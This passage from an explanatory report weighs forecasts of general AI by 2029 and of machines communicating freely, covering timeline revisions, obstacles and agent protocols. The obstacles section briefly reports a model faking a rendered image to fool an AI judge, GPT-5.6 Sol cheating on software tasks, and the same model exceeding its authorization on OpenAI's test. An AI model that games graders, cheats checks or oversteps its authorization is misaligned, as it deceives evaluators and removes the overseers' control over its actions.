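The rows are for different milestones, so we can't simply subtract one date from another. An automated coder, for example, should come before SAR, because choosing experiments is harder to automate than writing code. So Kokotajlo's forecast probably changed little between April and August, and the large revision came in November.

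AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR's new data showed the time horizon doubling faster, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The main reason for the November change was METR's assessment, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

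They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways, all of which assume that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
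| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and several use METR's estimate directly. Davidson's model assumes the third step of the argument, that software progress alone can sustain the acceleration.

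The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most care. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's August model would have a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only those runs is sensible if the model is right and its inputs were set too cautiously. But if Anthropic's progress came partly from something the model left out, those runs match the speed-up for the wrong reason, and their dates will be wrong too. In the median run of those kept, AI had the research taste of an ordinary human researcher by September 2026. That doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's and Kirgis's results, even allowing for stronger models inside the companies.

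Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the August error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the model gave a later date. They did not simply adopt February 2027 as their forecast. They acknowledge that the staff's reports may be too optimistic.

Mowshowitz agrees with moving the date earlier but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at "not so far under" 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of the people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. That may explain why one report changed their forecasts so much.

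OpenAI's plans also suggest a later date. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes a system that works under human supervision, which is easier to achieve than SAR. A company's goal isn't a median forecast, but OpenAI has little reason to set it too late.

### From AI research to other work

Lifland and colleagues' numbers imply that TED-AI would follow SAR quickly. If they gave SAR a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, then TED-AI would also arrive by December in two-thirds of the cases where SAR arrives that year. The usual reason, which Mowshowitz gives, is that a company with SAR can use it to build better AI of every kind.

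As Tadepalli objects, METR's report is no evidence for this step. Of the objections, this one matters most for the claim about 2029. AI research gives an AI quick feedback, since it can train a small model overnight and see whether the score rises. But a lawyer may wait two years to learn whether a contract was well drafted, and a better AI researcher can't shorten that wait.

However, such an AI might find ways to learn from far fewer examples, as people do when they study law without seeing a thousand contracts fail. The 2029 deadline also allows more time than the forecast for 2027. If SAR arrived at the end of 2027, AI would have two years to become competent in other fields, and AGI as Kurzweil defines it requires only the level of an educated person, not that of the best expert. The fourth step could therefore happen much more slowly than Lifland and colleagues expect and still meet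 the 2029 deadline.

### Why small changes move the date by years

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated. It traces their disagreements to different assumptions. Even small differences in those assumptions can produce very different forecast dates, because their effects compound over several years.

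Suppose SAR is six years away at the pace of progress before October 2025. The six years are only an example. Counting from December 2026, the date depends on the pace now and on how it changes:

| Pace now (old pace = 1) | What happens next | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Stays the same | Mid-2031 |
| 2 | Stays the same | December 2029 |
| 3 | Stays the same | December 2028 |
| 1.3 | Doubles every year | About January 2029 |
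| 2 | Doubles every year | July 2028 |
| 2 | Falls back towards 1, with the extra speed halving every year | Mid-2031 |

The first three rows cover METR's range, and their arrival dates differ by two and a half years. The last two start from the same pace today, but their dates differ by three years. If the pace keeps doubling, raising the distance to SAR from six years to 12 delays the arrival by only nine months, compared with three years if the pace stays at 2.

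The most important question is whether the speed-up will keep growing, and one year of data from one company can't answer it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Earlier accelerations had other causes. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the arrival of reasoning models had driven the previous one.

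Kokotajlo's April revision shows how sensitive the dates are to the settings. The December settings had the time horizon doubling every 5.5 months and required an 80% horizon of three working years for an automated coder. The April settings shortened these to four months and one working year. If the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours in April 2026 and the doubling time stays constant, reaching the required horizon takes about 66 months with the December settings (late 2031) and about 42 with the April settings (late 2029). Two reasonable changes therefore bring the date forward by two years. Kokotajlo's published medians were earlier than both dates because the model also lets progress accelerate.

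## Looking for what could delay general AI past 2029

The forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027 or 2028 depend on nothing blocking progress first. People who expect it later usually have a particular obstacle in mind, such as AI's inability to learn on the job or a shortage of electricity. An obstacle could delay general AI past 2029 only if it lasts about three more years, and most would delay only some kinds of general AI.

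For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), researchers asked experts what technical obstacles still prevent AI from automating most cognitive work. Most of the experts think that larger language models could be enough, so the report leaves out many of the deeper doubts. It still lists eight limitations, and AISI concluded that AI needs further advances on all of them.

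### Work that is hard to check

Companies train models by rewarding good answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Even after a business has succeeded or failed, people can't be sure that its strategy was the cause. Good judges also disagree about work that depends on taste. AISI found that AI matches human experts in some fields where answers are easy to check, but lags elsewhere.

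One reply is that AI can do the grading. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, tried this on freelance projects such as 3D models and advertisements. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes its AI judge, which opens the finished work in professional software and decides whether a client would accept it. Staff adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate for work from older AI models matched that of human graders. When they gave it work from two newer models, it accepted two to three times as many projects as people did.

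The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress. But training a model to score well with such a judge would be risky, because a judge that looks only at a picture would reward a fake one. In one project, a model built a crude 3D bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it.

Even work with automatic checks has this problem. METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

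A second reply is that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. In mathematics they did carry over, but only from checkable tests to checkable research. In September's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but still expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Results on the judgment tasks that METR and Epoch AI have tried since then support his view.

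This obstacle would most delay AI that beats top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) and AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. It would delay a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) less, because AI research gives quicker feedback. Kurzweil's AGI falls in between, because it also has to handle open-ended work, but only as well as an educated person, whose strategies often fail.

### Learning on the job

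A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed once training ends. During a task, the model can use the information in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but it loses what it learned there when the window is cleared. Some experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without "continual learning", in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release.

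*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes the broader objection that AI learns far more slowly than people do, and that more computing power can't make up for this. If that is right, companies need a new method, and three years is a short time to find and develop one. Getting from the first GPT in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 took about five years, although researchers now have better tools and AI to help them.

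The best-known test of quick learning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, then plan a solution. The games require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

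Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results that the foundation released on December 4:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had found in July that these two changes tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Much of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore a fault in the surrounding software, which is much easier to fix.

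Efficiency was no longer a problem on these puzzles either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI always learns more slowly than people. But a game is small and has fixed rules, and the player soon finds out whether a move worked. An accountant learns over months which clients answer late and which figures the boss never trusts, and much of that is never written down. ARC Prize plans a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, about creating new ideas, for early 2027.

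Companies may not need to solve continual learning to get past this obstacle. An agent that keeps good notes and finds the right one when needed could do many jobs without changing its connection strengths. A convincing test would be to put an agent in one job for three months and check whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end than at the start.

If the obstacle remains, AI could not get a full score on the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, because one of them is storing long-term memories. It probably also could not meet Kurzweil's or the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, since both require AI to do work that people learn partly on the job. The obstacle would hardly affect the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, because no conversation in it lasts longer than two hours.

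### Reliability over whole jobs

Small errors can ruin a long job. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and can't fix its mistakes, it completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its errors and goes back to fix them, but AISI points out that models are often confidently wrong, which makes errors harder to notice.

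The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best tests of whether AI can do whole jobs. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web design. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human graders compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, with no partial credit for work that is almost finished.

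When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, the highest score the Center for AI Safety had measured. One of its projects was to redesign a client's engagement ring around a different stone. Its design looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still not of professional quality. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

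The trend is more informative than the score. AI's odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 to about 3 to 16 in under eight months, a factor of 7.3. If they kept growing at that pace, AI would succeed on 90% of the projects by about late 2027. This is a rough guess from two points, and part of the rise came from larger budgets and better software around the models. The remaining projects may also be harder. Even at half that pace, though, AI would reach 90% well before the end of 2029.

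On these projects, missing skills also seem to matter more than small errors that add up. If accumulated errors were the main problem, AI would do worse on projects that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with length. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can't transcribe music or properly try out a fast-moving video game, which a specialist can do quickly.

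AI scores much higher on other tests. The Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* explains why, using OpenAI's test of professional tasks as an example. That test covers more of the labor market, but its tasks are self-contained and come with detailed instructions, while freelance clients often leave out things they assume a professional will know. The Remote Labor Index has the opposite bias, because it contains a lot of visual and audio work and little law or management. A score of 15.8% on it therefore doesn't mean AI can do 15.8% of all remote work.

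*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed every task researcher Anson Ho gave it from his own job, but that Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI later tested models on its own work, and none met the standard for employees.

Some faults disappear quickly once a company works on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorization. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test itself, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but an employer would care about this kind of fault.

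Poor reliability would delay general AI under every definition based on doing people's jobs. It would matter less under definitions that a system can satisfy in one good demonstration, such as the four-part Metaculus test.

### Physical work and robots

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of how hands move. Robots have to collect much of that data by trying things, and each attempt takes time and can break something. Video could help, but *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that AI can't yet learn from video nearly as well as from text, and that this isn't for lack of computing power or data.

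Forecasters are still fairly optimistic about robots. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they do the dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if the robot is as cheap and reliable as a person. The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4% chance.

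The scenarios behind that figure cover research, creative work and software as well as robots, and respondents chose the one that fitted best overall. An economist who expected excellent software but clumsy robots could still have chosen the moderate scenario.

Robots matter most for two of the milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor, because these include every physical task. A single task that no robot can do, such as repairing old plumbing in a cramped space, would prevent HLMI. The Metaculus test needs a robot only for its model car, and SAR, TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI don't depend on robots.

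### Chips, electricity, data and money

Much of AI's progress has come from training models with more computing power. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, allowing a run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Chip production would allow a run about 50,000 times as large, and data would allow one about 80,000 times as large. All these estimates had wide ranges, and Epoch AI thought a run as large as electricity allowed would be likely only if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

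Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, they would reach 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's in late 2029, 6.6 years after the model's release in March 2023. On these estimates, physical limits would start to slow training at about the deadline, too late to have much effect by then.

Training data could run short before 2029, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that models will use up the public stock of human-written text in 2028. Companies can make more data by having models solve problems and keeping the correct solutions, but this works best where a computer can check the answers. A shortage of text would therefore slow progress most in the fields where AI is already weakest.

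Money may be the first real limit. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* reported that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were on track to spend more than $250 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure. They actually spent about $410 billion on all capital projects, and Tom's Hardware expects that to rise 77% to $725 billion in 2026 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, 2026). Three more such rises would take annual spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of US GDP. Spending will almost certainly grow more slowly, even if investors stay enthusiastic.

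A slowdown in spending wouldn't stop AI from improving, because better software accounts for much of the progress. Suppose computing power and software each contribute half, and the computing power used in training runs starts doubling each year instead of quadrupling. Computing power then contributes half as much, and the overall pace falls by a quarter. A system expected in three years, in December 2029, would take four and arrive in December 2030. A sudden panic among investors could cause a longer delay, because companies might cancel data centers and also cut the experiments that lead to better software.

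A shortage of chips would also raise the price of running AI, which matters for HLMI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI because the definitions of both limit cost. On the Remote Labor Index, however, poor quality has so far been a much bigger problem than cost. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 at most $150 per project, which is little for a commissioned animation or building plan.

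### Deliberate slowdown and unreleased models

People could also decide to slow AI down. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #65* reports that in October 2025, 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. Companies continued developing AI. In the July 2026 statement, employees of AI companies asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

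The reasons to slow AI development get stronger as AI gets closer to automating its own research, but competition makes a slowdown less likely because a company or country that pauses alone falls behind. A slowdown would probably need a law or agreement covering the main competitors, and a way for them to check that everyone was complying.

How much a pause matters depends on when general AI would otherwise arrive. A one-year pause would delay an arrival in mid-2028 to mid-2029, still six months before the deadline, but it would push an arrival in mid-2029 past the deadline and make the forecast wrong. The prospect of a pause would therefore most reduce the probabilities given by forecasters who expect general AI shortly before the deadline.

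Companies can also finish a model and not sell it. In July 2026, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 just as restrictions on Fable 5 ended, according to the Center for AI Safety. Both developers have since released stronger models, so such limits have so far delayed public use by months at most. The delay could be much longer for a model that a company's staff considered dangerous.

A model that its developer keeps internal could meet some of the definitions but not others. SAR is about what AI can do for an AI company, so it could arrive without anyone outside knowing, as could TED-AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to be commercially available, so even a perfect system wouldn't count while its developer kept it private. Anyone who forecasts AGI by 2029 should decide in advance whether a secret system would count.

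### Why workplaces may change slowly

A system that can do most office work could exist in 2029 while most offices run much as they do now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three targets that forecasters often confuse: what AI can do, where people use it, and how far it changes society.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganizing companies and laws around them. The later stages depend on how quickly people and institutions change. They give the example of factory owners, who gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings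 and working methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also think slow adoption holds back AI's abilities, because developers learn what a product gets wrong by watching people use it.

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are adopting AI unusually quickly. Doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. Anyone with a phone can try a language model, which makes it much easier to test than electric power was for a factory owner. AI companies' revenue growth supports this reply.

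The electricity example also applies less to AI companies, which don't have to persuade cautious customers before using AI in their own research and can change their working methods in weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals will adopt AI slowly and still expect SAR too late. Their argument is strongest for AI's effects on the economy and weakest for the definitions based on what AI can do.

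Karger and colleagues asked economists to imagine that the rapid scenario had come true by 2030, with AI ahead of people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists still expected annual growth of only 3.5% and 55% of American adults in the labor force by 2050, compared with 62% now. So someone can expect something close to general AI by 2030 without expecting most jobs to vanish, although economists may be underestimating a technology with no close precedent. The survey also found that experts disagreed about the economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differed over how soon such AI would arrive.

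Freelance work is already changing, though so far the change looks gradual. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting as AI use grew. Projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an interest in showing that AI creates work, and the study covers only people who still hire freelancers, so it may miss clients who stopped.

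In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists which factors would block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the survey doesn't list their answers. The closest substitute is the set of reasons economists gave Karger and colleagues for expecting fairly ordinary growth: slow adoption, possible infrastructure bottlenecks, government policy, an aging population, and the history of earlier technologies. These would slow AI's effects on the economy, but only infrastructure bottlenecks and policy would also be likely to delay general AI itself.

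### Signs to watch for

The table gives signs that a reader could look for before the end of 2029.

| Obstacle | Sign that it is holding AI back | Sign that it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | AI keeps setting records in mathematics and programming, while experts reject its plans and designs | AI wins essay prizes and other contests with human judges, and AI graders agree with experts about new models |
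| Learning on the job | After three months, an agent still makes mistakes that people corrected in the first week | Agents get steadily better at a real job without their developers retraining them |
| Reliability | Remote Labor Index scores level off far below 90% | Clients accept about nine in ten projects, including audio and video work |
| Physical work | Robots work well only in places that people have prepared for them | One system can do ordinary jobs in an unfamiliar home or factory, and costs less than a person |
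| Chips, electricity and money | Companies cancel data centers, or the best models become more expensive to run | Training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, or models improve just as fast without that growth |
| Data | Progress stalls in fields without automatic checks after developers run out of new text | Models learn a new field from about as many examples as a student needs |
| Deliberate slowdown | A law or agreement limits training, or companies hold finished models back for a year or more | The main developers keep training larger models and sell them within months |
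| Slow adoption | AI passes tests of whole jobs, but employers keep people in the same roles | Employers reorganize whole departments around AI |

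## Judging whether machines communicate freely

Few of these obstacles affect the other half of the claim, that machines will communicate freely with each other by 2029. People mean at least four things by "freely". Machines were doing one of them in the 1970s, and another still works only in experiments.

| Meaning of "freely" | How to check it | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can exchange messages at all | One machine acts on a message from another | Met decades ago |
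| Machines from different makers can do so without prior arrangement | Two agents whose owners have never dealt with each other finish a task, and nobody writes software for that pair | Partly met, where both owners use the same protocol |
| No person starts or approves each exchange | A person sets a goal, and the agents decide when to contact each other and what to agree | Met inside companies and for routine transactions, unproven for deals between strangers' agents |
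| Machines use a form people can't read | The owners can't turn the messages into words, even with full access to both machines | Met only in experiments |

The last check mentions the owners because encryption routinely hides messages from outsiders. For example, a card terminal encrypts what it sends to the bank so that the bank can read it but a thief can't. None of the checks involves counting messages, so Kurzweil's forecast that most communication would not involve a human could come true without settling any of them.

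The fairest test of free communication is whether agents can deal with each other when their owners have arranged nothing beforehand and nobody approves each exchange. A card terminal fails because banks and card companies agreed on the message format long ago. A test that counted any exchange of messages would be too easy to be worth forecasting, and a test that required secrecy would not match what most people mean by "freely".

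### Fixed formats and the agent languages of the 1990s

Suppose a furniture shop needs a courier to deliver a sofa on Tuesday. With a fixed format, engineers at the two companies first agree what each part of a message holds. The shop's computer sends a row of values, such as a date, a weight of 78 and a postcode. The courier's computer treats 78 as kilograms because an engineer programmed it that way. If the shop switches to pounds and sends 172, the courier may send too large a van. The format may also have no field for saying that the customer lives on the third floor without a lift.

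Separate formats also require far more links than a shared one. If each of 200 shops agreed on a format with each of 30 couriers, engineers would have to write 200 × 30 = 6,000 links. With one shared format, each company needs only one link, for a total of 230. Many industries therefore standardized common messages such as orders and invoices, but the designers of a standard have to think of every kind of message in advance. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) made this objection to the device standards of the time: "we can't anticipate all possible future needs".

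In the early 1990s, researchers funded by DARPA, a US defense research agency, tried a more flexible approach called KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). Each message begins with a "performative", a word for what the sender is doing, such as asking or telling. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, developed a stricter version. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) explains that FIPA defined each type of message by the conditions for sending it and the effect it should have. For example, an agent that informs another of something should believe it and want the other to believe it too.

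Under FIPA's rules, the shop's agent could look up couriers in a directory, ask all of them for offers, accept the cheapest and receive a message once the sofa had arrived. No engineer would have to script that particular deal. But the messages still relied on a shared vocabulary, so both agents needed the same definitions of "third floor" and "lift".

FIPA's system never spread across the open web. The web works through simple, independent requests, whereas FIPA's agents held long conversations and had to remember earlier messages. Petrova and colleagues add that in the Agentcities experiment, even agents that followed the standard could work together only after their developers made extra agreements. According to *Coral Protocol* (2025), developers now often prefer ordinary language or JSON, a simple text format for labeled data.

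### The Semantic Web and Berners-Lee's forecasts

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, wanted to put the shared meanings into web pages. In a 1999 book quoted in *Berners-Lee's Conception of the Semantic Web*, he forecast that "machines talking to machines" would handle trade, bureaucracy and people's daily affairs.

An example in the 2001 article shows what he had in mind and is close to the fairest test of the claim. Lucy's mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, finds well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the insurance covers, and checks their open appointments against her calendar and her brother Pete's. Pete dislikes the first plan, so his agent searches again with stricter preferences, using data that Lucy's agent passes on. Lucy and Pete approve the final plan but none of the messages that produced it.

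The system relies on labels that programs can read. Each fact is a triple, such as (Dr. Hartman, works at, this clinic), and each term has its own web address that gives its definition. Berners-Lee and colleagues show why this matters with a story about a business that hires clowns to bring customers balloons on their birthdays. The clown service copies the customers' addresses without knowing that they are billing addresses. Many are post office boxes, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers. A program could avoid this mistake if "billing address" and "street address" had separate definitions.

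To book the sofa's delivery, the shop's agent would read labels on the courier's site that give its delivery area and maximum load. If the shop's files used "postcode" and the courier's used "zip code", a third page could list the two terms as equivalent. Somebody would still have to write the labels and equivalences.

Berners-Lee gave no deadline in the 1999 passage, and the 2001 article promised major new functions only "in the near future". In *The Semantic Web Revisited*, Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall (2006) conceded that the idea "remains largely unrealized". Programs that compared prices or bid in auctions were common, but developers had built each one by hand for a particular task.

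Pew Research Center's *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (2010) reports a survey of 895 internet experts and other users, who chose the more likely of two outcomes for 2020. 47% expected the Semantic Web to fall short of its creators' hopes and make little difference to average users, while 41% expected it to succeed to a significant degree. The pessimists were closer to the truth, but they made up only 53% of those who chose, which is little better than chance. The respondents were not a random sample, and they gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how sure either side was.

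Hogan, Lassila and Hendler write in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* that the Web that Lucy and Pete use is still "just out of reach" after 25 years. Lassila and Hendler also co-wrote the 2001 article.

Petrova and colleagues mainly blame incentives. A clinic would pay to label its pages, but the benefit would go to other people's agents, which hardly existed yet. Programs that reasoned from the labels also handled the web's many gaps and contradictions badly.

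But incentives can't be the whole explanation. Owners did add labels once search engines rewarded them with better-looking results. By 2016, more than 31% of web pages had labels from a shared vocabulary, Schema.org, and Hogan and colleagues report that most websites now carry labels in a format called JSON-LD. Lucy's agent still didn't appear, which supports another of Petrova and colleagues' conclusions, that the agents were not capable enough. The 2001 article had said that agents could manage without AI "on the scale of 2001's Hal". That seems to have been its most important mistake, because agents improved only when much stronger AI arrived.

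### How two agents book a delivery now

Developers now mostly build on two agent protocols, which are published standards for how agents exchange messages with tools or other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes the steps of an A2A exchange. For the sofa, they might go like this:

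1. The shop's agent fetches the courier's "agent card" from a standard address on the courier's website. The card lists what the courier's agent can do, where to send messages and how to log in.
2. The shop's agent logs in and asks, in ordinary English, for the courier to collect a 78-kilogram sofa on Tuesday morning and take it to a third-floor apartment without a lift.
3. The courier's agent opens a task, gives it a number and marks it as "working". It checks its own company's van schedule, perhaps through MCP. The shop's agent sees only what the courier's agent chooses to return.
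4. No van is free that morning, so the courier's agent changes the status to "input required" and offers 2 p.m. The shop's agent checks the customer's calendar and accepts.
5. The courier's agent returns a confirmation and marks the task as "completed".

The protocol fixes the message's envelope, including the address, login, task number and eight possible statuses, but the content can be ordinary language. Nobody had to define "third floor without a lift", because the language model inside the courier's agent learned from ordinary text what the phrase means and why two people should come. A model would probably also notice the problem with "PO Box 112" on the clown's list. The main change language models brought is that developers no longer have to agree on every term beforehand.

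This flexibility can let misunderstandings go unnoticed. A program that reads a fixed format usually reports an error when it encounters an unrecognized term, whereas a language model may guess. If one agent uses "Tuesday" to mean this Tuesday and the other interprets it as next Tuesday, both can mark the task as completed, but nobody will collect the sofa on the expected day. A2A messages can also carry structured data, so developers can put the date and price in fixed fields and leave the rest in ordinary language.

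The shop's agent also can't learn from a language model which couriers exist. FIPA had a directory for this, but A2A does not define a standard one, so the agent needs a private list, a search tool or an address that somebody has given it. Hogan and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that the problems of finding and combining services would return with the new agents.

### How widely companies use the protocols

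MCP has the largest adoption figures, measured in downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the code packages programmers use to add the protocol to their software. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported 97 million SDK downloads a month in December 2025. Monthly downloads were nearly 500 million by July 2026, according to the project's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives a figure of about 656 million over 30 days in November 2026.

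If these counts are comparable, monthly downloads have doubled about every four months. But one busy company can account for thousands of downloads, because companies' automated systems often fetch the same package again each time they rebuild a program. And MCP mostly connects agents to tools, such as a calendar or a database. The figures show that agents are reaching far more software than before, but they are weak evidence that agents are talking to each other.

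The evidence on A2A is more relevant, but there is much less of it. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organizations grew from over 50 to over 150 in a year, including the competitors Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. But support can mean anything from using the protocol daily to displaying a logo on a web page, and the announcement doesn't give the number of messages or tasks. According to a caption in Rijo, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. That is a small group, but it suggests many companies have yet to adopt the protocol.

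Some deployments are already large. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to hand work to agents inside apps. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, is connecting to Huawei's assistant and others so that users can ask an assistant to start a call or send a message. These are exchanges between different companies' agents, but the companies arranged them in advance, a person starts each one, and the process requires two authorizations.

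Competing standards could still divide agents into groups that can't communicate with each other. IBM reduced that risk in August 2025 by merging its own agent protocol into A2A. But more protocols have appeared since, and Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, was still asking in October how companies should make sense of them all.

### Teams of agents and why they fail

Agents communicate most freely when one company runs them all. Nobody could have approved every message among the thousands of agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Some teams need little communication. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described 16 agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. The agents could not message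 each other directly. Each claimed a job by putting a short text file in a shared folder, which kept the others from starting the same job.

Other teams did much worse. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven systems in which several language models work together, and found failure rates between 41% and 87% on the tasks tested. It identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The largest group was poor design, such as unclear roles or instructions. Breakdowns between agents made up about a third, and the rest came from poor checking of the finished work. In one breakdown, an agent had the information that a login required a phone number but did not pass it to the agent trying to log in.

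Those models are old, so the failure rates probably overstate how often today's agents fail, but the pattern may last longer. In December 2025, Kim and colleagues at Google and elsewhere published *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and team design. On a financial analysis task that agents could divide among themselves, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

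This is probably because each handover loses information. If one agent plans the sofa's route and another loads the van, the second may not know why the first put the sofa near the door. Mistakes also spread. Kim and colleagues estimated that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of about 17, compared with about four when a coordinator checked their work.

This matters for the forecast because companies have no reason to connect agents where one would do better alone. More capable models could reduce the need for communication within a company. They wouldn't remove that need between companies, because the shop's agent can't see the courier's schedule without asking.

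### A social network for agents

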